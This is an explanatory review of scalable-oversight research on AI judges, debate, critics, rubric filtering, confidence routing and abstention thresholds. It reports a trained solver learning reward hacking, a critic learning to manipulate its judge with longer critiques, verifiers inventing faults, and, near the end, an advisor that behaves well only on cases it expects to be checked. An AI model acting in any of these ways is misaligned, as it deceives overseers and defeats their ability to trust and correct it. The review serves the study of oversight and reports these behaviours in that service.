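Debate did less well when compared with a judge that answered alone. It clearly helped on reading tasks where the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, though judges did even better when they could read the article. On the other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, debate had a small advantage or none. Much of its benefit may therefore come from giving the judge evidence it couldn't otherwise see.

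In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. Open debate made them much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Whether debate improves accuracy depends on how often the advisor is wrong. If adding an opponent led the judge to reject an additional 20 percent of wrong answers and an additional 5 percent of right ones, accuracy would improve only if the advisor were wrong more than a fifth of the time.

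### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured how reading a debate or questioning a single advisor changes an opinion the judge already holds. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. Participants picked the statement they thought was true, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and picked again.

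| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Right answers abandoned | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Average confidence before | 57 | 58 |
| Average confidence after | 73 | 68 |

Consultancy corrected people's mistakes about as often as debate did, but it also led many people to abandon right answers. The opponent in a debate helped mainly by preventing this. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did, although it didn't improve their accuracy.

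The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but the group had started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Its final accuracy was only nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The difference in how many people abandoned right answers is stronger evidence.

For AI judges, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
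|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant, though Claude Sonnet 4's loss came close. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy too, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had less to gain than people and more to lose. Any difference between people and models therefore partly reflects their starting points, which were near 50 percent for people and near 85 percent for models.

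The AI judges were also told to hold a true or false general belief about the topic, which was meant to give them a comparable starting point. Their average accuracy before the debate fell to about 50 percent. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50 to 60 percent but left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged. Claude tended to become more attached to its assigned belief, and when that belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent. Consultancy had the opposite effect, raising Claude's accuracy from 11 to 21 percent when the belief was false and lowering it from 92 to 75 percent when the belief was true, as one would expect from a judge that defers to whoever is arguing. Some of these changes may only reflect how the models interpreted the instruction to play a role.

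### When debate helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a condition that could explain such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic decides whether to agree. The judge, a weaker model, then accepts or rejects the solution. The paper compares this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

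The table shows the gain from debate in points of macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often judges that reached the correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
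| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges, whose critics were better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Those two judges also checked less after a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objection instead of testing it. Because both differences appeared in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant.

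For debate to help, the debater must be better than the judge at checking solutions, rather than at producing them. In all five pairs, the debater solved more problems than the judge and was better at checking solutions than at finding them, but neither fact predicted where debate would help.

The three judges that benefited ended up within three points of their critic's macro-F1, which suggests that they largely adopted its verdicts. A judge that does this can improve only by as much as the critic outperforms it, even though in theory an equally accurate critic should also help if it makes different mistakes.

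In the three pairs that benefited, debate raised the hit rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false-alarm rate roughly unchanged, so the judges became more sensitive rather than just stricter. The critic's first statement produced the whole gain. Adding rebuttals changed only 1 to 6 percent of the verdicts, so a developer who only needs a verdict can stop after one critique.

### Training against an opponent

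Rebuttals may be more useful when the judge's verdicts are used to train a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used verdicts from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems. When the model trained without an opponent, its rewards kept rising but its accuracy eventually fell, because it had learned reward hacking, in this case writing wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

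In the other version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge favoured the solution less. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained it on the correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between those last two figures. It also kept accuracy near its peak, which helps developers who have no answer key and so can't tell when to stop training. With an even weaker judge, reward hacking began sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

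The critic can learn to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, including those about correct solutions. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, which also limits what an honest critic can explain. They think that, by default, such training probably teaches the critic to manipulate the judge.

### Advisors that may concede

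Debaters have to defend their answer even if the other side persuades them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this rule. Two advisors that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then decides.

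They tested this on 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of two advisors had initially been right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker than the advisors. The table shows the average accuracy for each pair of advisors:

| Source of the final answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
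| judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| judge after two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| always the more accurate advisor | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

In every case, one of the two advisors was right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50 percent, and debate did no better. Disagreement resolution scored 62.1 percent, but a developer who knew the advisors' track records could have done slightly better by always following Claude Sonnet 4 in the first pair and Kimi K2 in the second.

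Disagreement resolution still helps when neither advisor has the better record. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on a subset of questions where each advisor had been right about half the time, so following either one would have scored about 50 percent. Disagreement resolution averaged 59 percent, while debate averaged 42 percent.

The judge contributes little to these results. The advisors reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers that the researchers analysed. When an advisor gives up a right answer for a wrong one, neither advisor defends the right answer to the judge, and models with correlated errors may be especially prone to this. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often settled on the wrong answer, so disagreement resolution scored only about 38 percent. Two separate arguments, which kept the disagreement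 visible, scored about 57 percent. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution for this pair of advisors.

### Why guaranteed benefit requires a better advisor

Jiang and colleagues also prove that at least one advisor must be more capable than the judge if some way of organising the advisors' discussion would make the judge more accurate and no way would make it less accurate.

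The proof considers what can go wrong if neither advisor is more capable.

1. Two equally weak advisors disagree, and one of them is right. Each is equally likely to be the one.
2. Under the rules of their discussion, both adopt the first advisor's answer. This agreed answer is right half the time.
3. The judge accepts an agreed answer except in a small share ε of cases. Even if it is right every time it refuses, its accuracy is at most (1 − ε)/2 + ε = 1/2 + ε/2.

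If ε is 2 percent, the judge's accuracy is at most 51 percent. A judge that would be right 70 percent of the time on its own therefore loses at least 19 percentage points.

The theorem is about a guarantee that covers every possible set of rules, including bad ones like these. A less capable advisor can still help under good rules, and a more capable one can still do harm. The proof also assumes that the judge nearly always accepts what the advisors agree on. GPT-4o-mini did, but a judge that gave the agreed answer only the weight it deserved would avoid this loss.

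A second assumption is that the advisors follow their instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues say both debate and disagreement resolution are vulnerable to a dishonest model. But disagreement resolution may be more exposed, because a dishonest advisor only has to persuade the other advisor for the judge to accept the result. In a debate, the opponent would still argue against it.

### The deference baseline

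An overseer can always defer to the advisor by accepting whatever it recommends, so a more elaborate procedure is worth the effort only if it is more accurate than deference. Standard consultancy assigns the advisor the correct answer half the time, so deference scores 50 percent. If the advisor chooses its own answer, deference is as accurate as the advisor, which may be hard to beat.

Let a be the advisor's accuracy on questions with two possible answers. An overseer that sometimes overrules the advisor does better than deference only if

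(share of wrong advice overruled) / (share of right advice overruled) > a / (1 − a)

If an advisor is right 75 percent of the time, an overseer does better than always following it only if it overrules wrong advice at more than 3 times the rate at which it overrules right advice. An overseer that overrules 10 percent of the right advice must therefore overrule more than 30 percent of the wrong advice. If the advisor is right 95 percent of the time, the rate for wrong advice must be more than 19 times as high, so the overseer has to be much better at recognising when the advisor is wrong.

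Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered more questions correctly than either the model or people working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They proposed a simpler explanation than skilful questioning, which is that many people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Someone who knows 20 percent of the answers and otherwise follows a model that is right 75 percent of the time will score 80 percent without detecting an error. This advantage shrinks as models become able to answer whatever people can.

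Recchia and colleagues then chose subjects most people know little about: law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people questioned an older OpenAI model that was right 75 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have done better by copying the model's answers.

Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall than the other participants. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with AI judges in open debate.

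In the second experiment, 106 people read GPT-4's answers with its reasoning and then spent up to about 20 minutes researching each question online. They were right 74 percent of the time, again no better than the model's 75 percent. A list of points to check, also written by GPT-4, did not help. Ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers scored 73 percent.

After the research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually includes some true claims, and participants who confirmed those may have thought they had confirmed the whole answer. The same could happen to an overseer that receives no explicit argument but can guess what the advisor would say.

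### One advisor with an interest in the verdict

An overseer often hears from only one side, such as a coding agent defending its own command. Deferring to the advisor is a poor baseline here because its track record may not apply when the advisor has a stake in the outcome. An agent that usually describes its work accurately may still defend every command it proposes. If it would give the same defence whether or not the command was safe, the overseer should give that defence no weight.

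The simplest remedy is to add an independent critic that is better than the overseer at spotting bad work, and have the overseer check the critic's objections. Without a critic, the overseer can still test particular claims. For example, if the agent says the user approved a command earlier, the overseer can look for that approval in the user's messages. It should also look for reasons the command might be unsafe, since checking only the agent's claims invites confirmation bias.

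*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) turns this into a formal rule. The overseer accepts a claim only after the claim passes enough checks that the overseer ran itself. Each check must have a known upper limit on the chance that a false claim will pass, whatever the advisor says.

For example, an advisor might claim that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The overseer can draw a random list x of zeros and ones and test whether A(Bx) equals Cx, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. A wrong C passes this check at most half the time, so it passes five independent checks at most 1 time in 32. The advisor can't improve these odds with a persuasive argument.

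More checks also give the overseer more chances to wrongly fail a true claim. If it does so in 2 percent of checks, a true claim passes five checks only about 90 percent of the time. The larger limitation is that few claims can be checked this way. For a claim such as "this summary is fair", nobody can say how likely it is to pass if it is false, so the guarantee does not apply.

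## Methods for deciding when to follow advice

An overseer whose checks may miss false claims can still follow advice that seems reliable and otherwise decide as if it had received no advice. To do this, it needs a way to tell good advice from bad.

### Training a judge to reject bad rubrics

After finding that good rubrics help small judges and poor ones hurt them, Kawabata and Sugawara built C2, a system that learns to tell the two apart. It needs only pairs of answers in which the better answer is known. For each pair:

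1. A base model compares the two answers without a rubric. Its margin, m₀, is the logarithm of the probability it gives the better answer minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the worse one. A positive margin means that it picks the right answer.
2. The same model writes 16 rubrics and judges the pair again with each of them, which gives a new margin, m, for each rubric.
3. A rubric counts as helpful if m is greater than both 0 and m₀, and as misleading if m is less than both.
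4. C2 keeps the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one. If it lacks either kind, it samples again up to five times and then drops the pair.

Suppose the model gives the better answer a probability of 60 percent without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80 percent is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30 percent is misleading. One that lowers it to 55 percent is neither, because the model still picks the better answer.

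The method then uses these rubrics to train two models, a generator and a judge. The generator learns to write rubrics like the helpful ones and unlike the misleading ones. The judge trains on pairs with a helpful rubric, a misleading rubric or none. When there is a rubric, the judge must label it "helpful" or "misleading" before giving a verdict. It receives a reward for getting each right, and the verdict counts twice as much as the label. The judge's instructions state that the rubric may be wrong, and require the judge to work out what an ideal answer would contain before assessing the rubric.

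For a new pair of answers, the generator writes one rubric. If the judge labels the rubric helpful, C2 keeps the judge's verdict. If the judge labels it misleading, C2 discards the verdict and has the judge compare the answers again without the rubric in its prompt. The judge therefore doesn't have to disregard something it has just read, which warnings did not reliably get models to do in the anchoring experiments.

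Some bad rubrics are easy to recognise. In one example, a user wants a program that finds the common elements of two arrays without extra data structures. A poor rubric requires the program to store its results in a list but also penalises it for using one. A judge can spot this contradiction without knowing which answer is better.

### How well C2 works

C2 raised Tulu3-8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 55.0 to 58.3 percent and Qwen3-8B's from 74.7 to 78.5 percent, compared with ordinary judges trained on the same preferences without rubrics. Qwen3-8B with C2 matched an ordinary judge that receives rubrics from a model four times its size. Tulu3-8B with C2 remained 12 points less accurate than an ordinary judge with such rubrics.

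Kawabata and Sugawara then tested what happens as rubrics get worse. They used the 300 pairs for which they had both a good and a poor rubric, and varied the share of pairs that came with the good one:

| Judge | 90% good rubrics | 10% good rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 73% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, C2 | 76% | 70% |
| Tulu3-8B, ordinary | 53% | 39% |
| Tulu3-8B, C2 | 51% | 46% |

Qwen3-8B lost only 6 points with C2, compared with 21 without it. With C2, it scored 70 percent, well above the 61 percent that the ordinary judge scored on these pairs with no rubric. Falling back to judging without a rubric can't explain that difference, so C2's training probably also made the judge better at judging unaided.

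Rejecting rubrics worked badly for the weaker model, whether most of the rubrics were good or poor. When most were good, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge, apparently because it rejected some useful ones. When most were poor, it accepted enough of them that it scored 46 percent, below the 50 percent the ordinary judge scored with no rubric. A judge has to be fairly capable before it can be trusted to decide which advice to ignore.

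To find out which parts of C2 matter, Kawabata and Sugawara removed them one at a time and averaged the results over three benchmarks:

| Version | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| full C2 | 64.5% | 83.5% |
| generator without training | 63.3% | 82.0% |
| ordinary judge that never rejects a rubric | 62.7% | 81.2% |
| training without misleading rubrics | 60.9% | 80.7% |

The researchers conclude that deciding which rubrics to trust matters more than writing better ones. However, the two relevant versions differ by less than a point, which is little more than the variation between training runs. Training only on helpful rubrics gives a judge no incentive to learn to reject bad ones, and the misleading examples made the largest difference for both models.

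C2 generates 2.3 to 2.4 times as much text per case as an ordinary judge. To check whether the extra computation explained C2's advantage, the researchers gave the ordinary judge 2.5 votes for every C2 vote and compared the two judges' majority verdicts. On one benchmark, C2 stayed 2 to 3 points ahead with Tulu3-8B and about 2 points ahead with Qwen3-8B, regardless of the number of votes.

Some of C2's rubrics include a reference answer as well as criteria. The generator sees both answers being compared, and training rewards whatever moves the judge towards the right one. For a problem about greatest common divisors, the rubric has the judge check whether the answer gives 72, the correct result. This check would mislead the judge if the generator had solved the problem wrongly.

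### Checking a critic's claims

A critique makes specific claims, so another model can check whether they are true. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained such a model for mathematical proofs. Their first model, the verifier, reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). At first, its reward depended on how close this score was to an expert's:

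reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This rule has a loophole. A verifier that scores a fatally flawed proof 0 earns the full reward even when every fault it lists is invented. The score would be right, but anyone who used the critique to repair the proof would fix the wrong things.

The researchers therefore had mathematicians rate whether the faults named in the verifier's critiques existed and justified its score. They then trained a second verifier to predict these ratings and multiplied the first verifier's reward by the predicted rating, so a correct score supported by invented faults received little or no reward.

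The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second-level verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so part of the improvement may come from the first verifier learning to write critiques that the second rates highly. Better critiques help an overseer that reads them, but not one that uses only the scores.

Second-level checks, which have to remove false objections without removing real ones, become more important when an overseer requests many critiques. Suppose a verifier finds a subtle gap in a proof only 5 percent of the time. At least one of 64 independent attempts would find it 96 percent of the time. But if each attempt also has a 5 percent chance of reporting a nonexistent fault in a sound proof, 64 attempts would produce at least one false objection to 96 percent of sound proofs.

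Shao and colleagues use this combination to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof several times. When an analysis reports a fault, the second-level verifier checks that analysis several times, and a majority of the checks must confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof counts as correct. The procedure discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

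In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and checks showed that they agreed well with experts' judgments. The approach works because confirming a stated fault is easier than finding one. It can't catch a kind of error that the verifier never notices, because all 64 attempts would miss it. The proofs it discards are also likely to be harder than average, because its checks gave no clear result on them.

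A critique can sway the second-level verifier that reads it. *ScalePRM* (2025) asks the verifier to think about how it would verify each step without referring to the original verification. This is only a partial safeguard, because the critique is still in the prompt. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has the verifier compare the claimed faults with those that experts marked, and forbids it to grade the proof again. This makes the check easier, but it works only on proofs that experts have already examined.

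### Filtering critiques by their results

A filter can also learn which critiques tend to lead to correct verdicts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model that writes its own principles, critiques the answers by them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. It does this up to 32 times per case and adds up the scores. A separate filter model rates each critique on how likely it is to have led to the right result, and only the highest-rated critiques count:

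| Critiques that count | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| all 32 | 71.0% |
| best 16 of 32 | 72.8% |
| best 8 of 32 | 72.7% |
| best 1 of 32 | 71.5% |

Using only the critique that the filter ranked highest was hardly better than counting all of them. The filter seems to be better at identifying poor critiques than at finding the best one, so discarding the worst and taking a vote among the rest works better. Filtering also saves computation. With only 8 critiques per case, the filtered vote scored 72.0 percent, higher than an unfiltered vote with 32 critiques.

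A correct verdict is weak evidence of a good critique when there are only two possible verdicts. A judge that guesses is right half the time, and training that rewards correct verdicts will also reward the bad critiques behind lucky ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, therefore grade the critique as well. From 12,000 comparisons with critiques by people, one model learns to list the key points that a good critique should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique, which gives a score of

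2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 6/9, or 0.67. Incorrect points cost more than missing ones, which discourages the judge from padding its critique with guesses. Only critiques with a correct verdict earn this extra reward, so a judge can't make up for a wrong verdict with a plausible critique. The method improved both of the models that Li and colleagues trained, on all seven benchmarks.

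If a critique is supposed to improve an answer, the most direct test is to revise the answer and see whether the result is right. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a small model, Phi-4-mini, criticise the answers of the larger Phi-4, which then revised them. To measure how much the quality of the critique mattered, they also reused a single critique on all 16 of Phi-4's answers to a question. The best critiques had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the worst had done the opposite. The table shows how often at least one of the 16 final answers was right:

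| Critique | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| a new one for each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| best, reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| random, reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| worst, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On the instruction task, even the worst critiques led to much better results than no critique. Some of that improvement may come from giving Phi-4 a second attempt, because the experiment has no condition in which it revises without a critique. The gap between the best and worst critiques, 9 points on the science questions and 3 on the instructions, is better evidence that critique quality matters.

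For training, Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant. The relevance check is necessary because a useless critique passes the correctness test whenever the original answer was already right. C2 avoids this problem by comparing the judge's margin with each rubric to its margin without one. With training on Jin and colleagues' filtered critiques, another strong model's average accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7 percent, then fell to 39.3 percent by the end.

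### Routing by confidence

A developer can decide beforehand who has the final word on which cases, instead of assessing each piece of advice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An AI fact-checker researched each sentence up to 50 times. Its verdict was the majority result, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that result. People recruited online also rated the sentences.

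Where the fact-checker's confidence was above 62 percent, its verdict stood. The other 280 sentences went to the human raters:

| Who decides | All sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| people (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI or people, depending on the AI's confidence | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| the same, but people see evidence the AI found | 91.3% | 84.5% |

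Routing helped because the sentences that were hardest for the AI were not equally hard for people. Without routing, when people rated all the sentences with the AI's help, they did better than unassisted people but not better than the AI alone.

On the low-confidence sentences, where the AI was wrong about 40 percent of the time, the kind of assistance affected raters' accuracy. Showing raters only search results and quotations raised their individual accuracy from 71 to 79 percent where the AI's verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. Overall, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did no better than unassisted raters.

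By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75 to 83 percent. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than having no assistance. Routing to unassisted people still worked, with 90.3 percent of the final verdicts correct. Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, because raters who saw the evidence could have taken part in previous rounds. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the results, which makes the figures slightly too favourable.

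Routing sentences to people does not catch the AI's confident mistakes. Of the AI's roughly 236 errors, about 111 were on sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so were on sentences where it was confident enough for its verdict to stand.

### Abstaining below a tested threshold

A threshold needs a safety margin because a small sample of labelled cases can make an overseer look better than it is. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a way to set such a threshold in *Trust or Escalate*. Their judge compares two answers and gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the case passes to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

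They choose the threshold with about 500 cases that people have already judged. Starting with a very high threshold, they count the cases above it and the judge's errors on them. They then calculate the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this count. If n cases include k errors, it is the largest R for which

P(at most k errors in n cases, if the true error rate is R) ≥ 0.1

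The method lowers the confidence threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit on the judge's error rate exceeds the tolerated rate. Suppose the tolerated rate is 10 percent. If the judge makes 5 errors in 100 confident cases, the upper limit is about 9 percent, so the threshold is acceptable. If the judge makes 1 error in 20 confident cases, the observed error rate is also 5 percent, but the upper limit is 18 percent, so the threshold fails.

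GPT-4 agreed with people about 78 percent of the time when it judged every case in a set of chatbot answer comparisons. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85 percent agreement and used a chain of three judges, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-4, which gave verdicts on 63 percent of cases. They repeated the procedure with 1,000 random divisions of the data, and it met the target in 91 percent of them. Choosing GPT-4's confidence threshold by its observed error rate, without the safety margin, met the target only 54 percent of the time. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence reached 85 percent almost never met it.

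The system can judge more cases when the judge's confidence tracks its accuracy more closely. Judges were badly overconfident when the researchers measured confidence by the probability a judge assigned to its verdict or by asking the judge to state its confidence. The researchers got better estimates by having the judge imitate several human annotators, using a few examples of each one's preferences, and averaging the results. This roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error.

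The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption. They set the threshold on answers from some models and applied it to answers from others, and the method still met its targets more than 90 percent of the time. Moving to harder tasks could change the judge's error rate much more. Abstaining also leaves the most difficult cases undecided. People agreed with one another less on the cases where the system abstained (82 percent) than on those it judged (90 percent).

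A developer can use the same procedure to decide when an overseer should follow an advisor. The developer counts the advisor's errors, rather than the judge's, on labelled cases, and the overseer follows the advice only above the resulting threshold.

### Judging first without the advice

An overseer needs its own opinion to weigh advice against, and that opinion is no longer independent once the overseer has read the advice. It should therefore record a verdict before seeing the advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring people to decide before they saw an AI's advice reduced over-reliance.

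When the overseer is a language model, its blind verdict should come from a separate run. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma tended to keep its first answer when it could see it and was too quick to change it when it couldn't. An ordinary program can avoid both problems by comparing the blind verdict with the advice and applying a fixed rule when they disagree.

Blind judging adds a run for each case, and it can waste good advice if the rule for disagreements is too cautious. The vigilance harness that Robinson and colleagues tested, which includes a blind choice of this kind, lost most of the benefit of helpful advice. If the overseer knows very little about the subject, its blind verdict is close to a guess and is of almost no use in deciding whether to follow the advice.

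A developer can save computation by requesting advice only when the overseer's blind verdict is uncertain. In Jain and colleagues' data, this would have required advice on 15 percent of the sentences. But the overseer would then receive no advice on its confident mistakes, which were more than half of all its mistakes.

### A worked case

Suppose an AI overseer reviews a change to a program that sells concert tickets. The overseer has 500 earlier changes of known quality, 100 flawed and 400 sound. The numbers are invented.

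**Blind verdict.** The overseer reads the change without advice and accepts it with 80 percent confidence. On the labelled changes, it was right 80 percent of the time when it was this confident, so it is well calibrated.

**Check of the advice.** The advisor recommends rejection on the claim that two customers who buy the last ticket at the same moment would both be charged. A separate run receives this claim and the code, without the recommendation or the blind verdict. It finds nothing in the code to prevent a double sale, but the database might prevent one, and the overseer can't see how the database is set up. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. If the overseer could simulate two purchases at once, the result would confirm or refute the claim, and the remaining steps would be unnecessary.

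**Reliability of the advice.** In the labelled cases, the advisor raised objections that passed this kind of check against 60 of the 100 flawed changes and 40 of the 400 sound ones. Such an objection is six times as common for flawed changes (60 percent) as for sound ones (10 percent). By Bayes' rule, it raises the probability of a flaw from 20 to 60 percent.

This calculation assumes that the advisor is as good at finding flaws the overseer misses as it is at finding other flaws. The overseer can test this by looking only at the 100 labelled changes that it had accepted with about 80 percent confidence. Of these, 20 were flawed, and the advisor raised a plausible objection to 7 of them, as well as to 8 of the 80 sound ones. The two models tend to overlook the same flaws. Of the 15 changes that drew a plausible objection, as the present one did, 7 were flawed, so the probability of a flaw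 is 47 percent rather than 60.

The advice has more than doubled the probability of a flaw, but it does not justify a confident rejection. With only 15 comparable cases, the true probability could easily be anywhere from 30 to 65 percent. The overseer should pass the change to a person or a stronger model that can inspect the database. If it must decide alone, it should reject the change if missing a flaw would be more than about 1.1 times as bad as rejecting sound work (53/47), which is probably true for a program that charges customers.

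The overseer would have rejected the change without learning how uncertain the case was if it had copied the advisor, and ignoring the advisor would have led it to accept a change with nearly an even chance of being flawed.

### The need for known answers

The last estimate rested on 15 labelled cases out of 500. All of these methods need such cases, either to learn what good advice looks like or to measure how far they can trust a level of confidence:

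| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| C2 | about 5,000 pairs in which the better answer is known |
| second-level verifier (Shao and colleagues) | experts' ratings of proofs and of critiques |
| filtered votes (Liu and colleagues) | comparisons in which the best answer is known |
| filtering by revision (Jin and colleagues) | the correct answer to each training question |
| grading critiques (Li and colleagues) | 60,000 pairs with a label for the better answer, 12,000 of them with critiques by people |
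| routing (Jain and colleagues) | a well-calibrated AI and labelled cases to set the threshold |
| abstention (Jung and colleagues) | about 500 human verdicts on similar cases |

Developers have the fewest known answers for the tasks that are hardest to oversee. They can't collect hundreds of reliable labels for work that experts need days to check or can't tell is right. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels to become harder to obtain as AI improves. Calibration has the same problem, because a developer has to compare verdicts with the truth to find out whether 80 percent confidence means 80 percent accuracy.

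Guarding against rare but serious mistakes requires the most labels. By Jung and colleagues' formula, an overseer that makes no errors on its labelled cases needs 22 of them to show, with 90 percent confidence, that its error rate is at most 10 percent. It needs 230 for a limit of 1 percent and about 2,300 for 0.1 percent.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* reduces the need for experts by labeling new proofs automatically. The system still needed expert ratings to start, and it can miss errors that neither of its verifiers detects. Labels from easier tasks can also replace some expert labels, but an advisor that is reliable on easy work may not be reliable on hard work. A dishonest advisor could even behave well on cases it expects a developer to check, which would make its track record most misleading on the cases that nobody can check.
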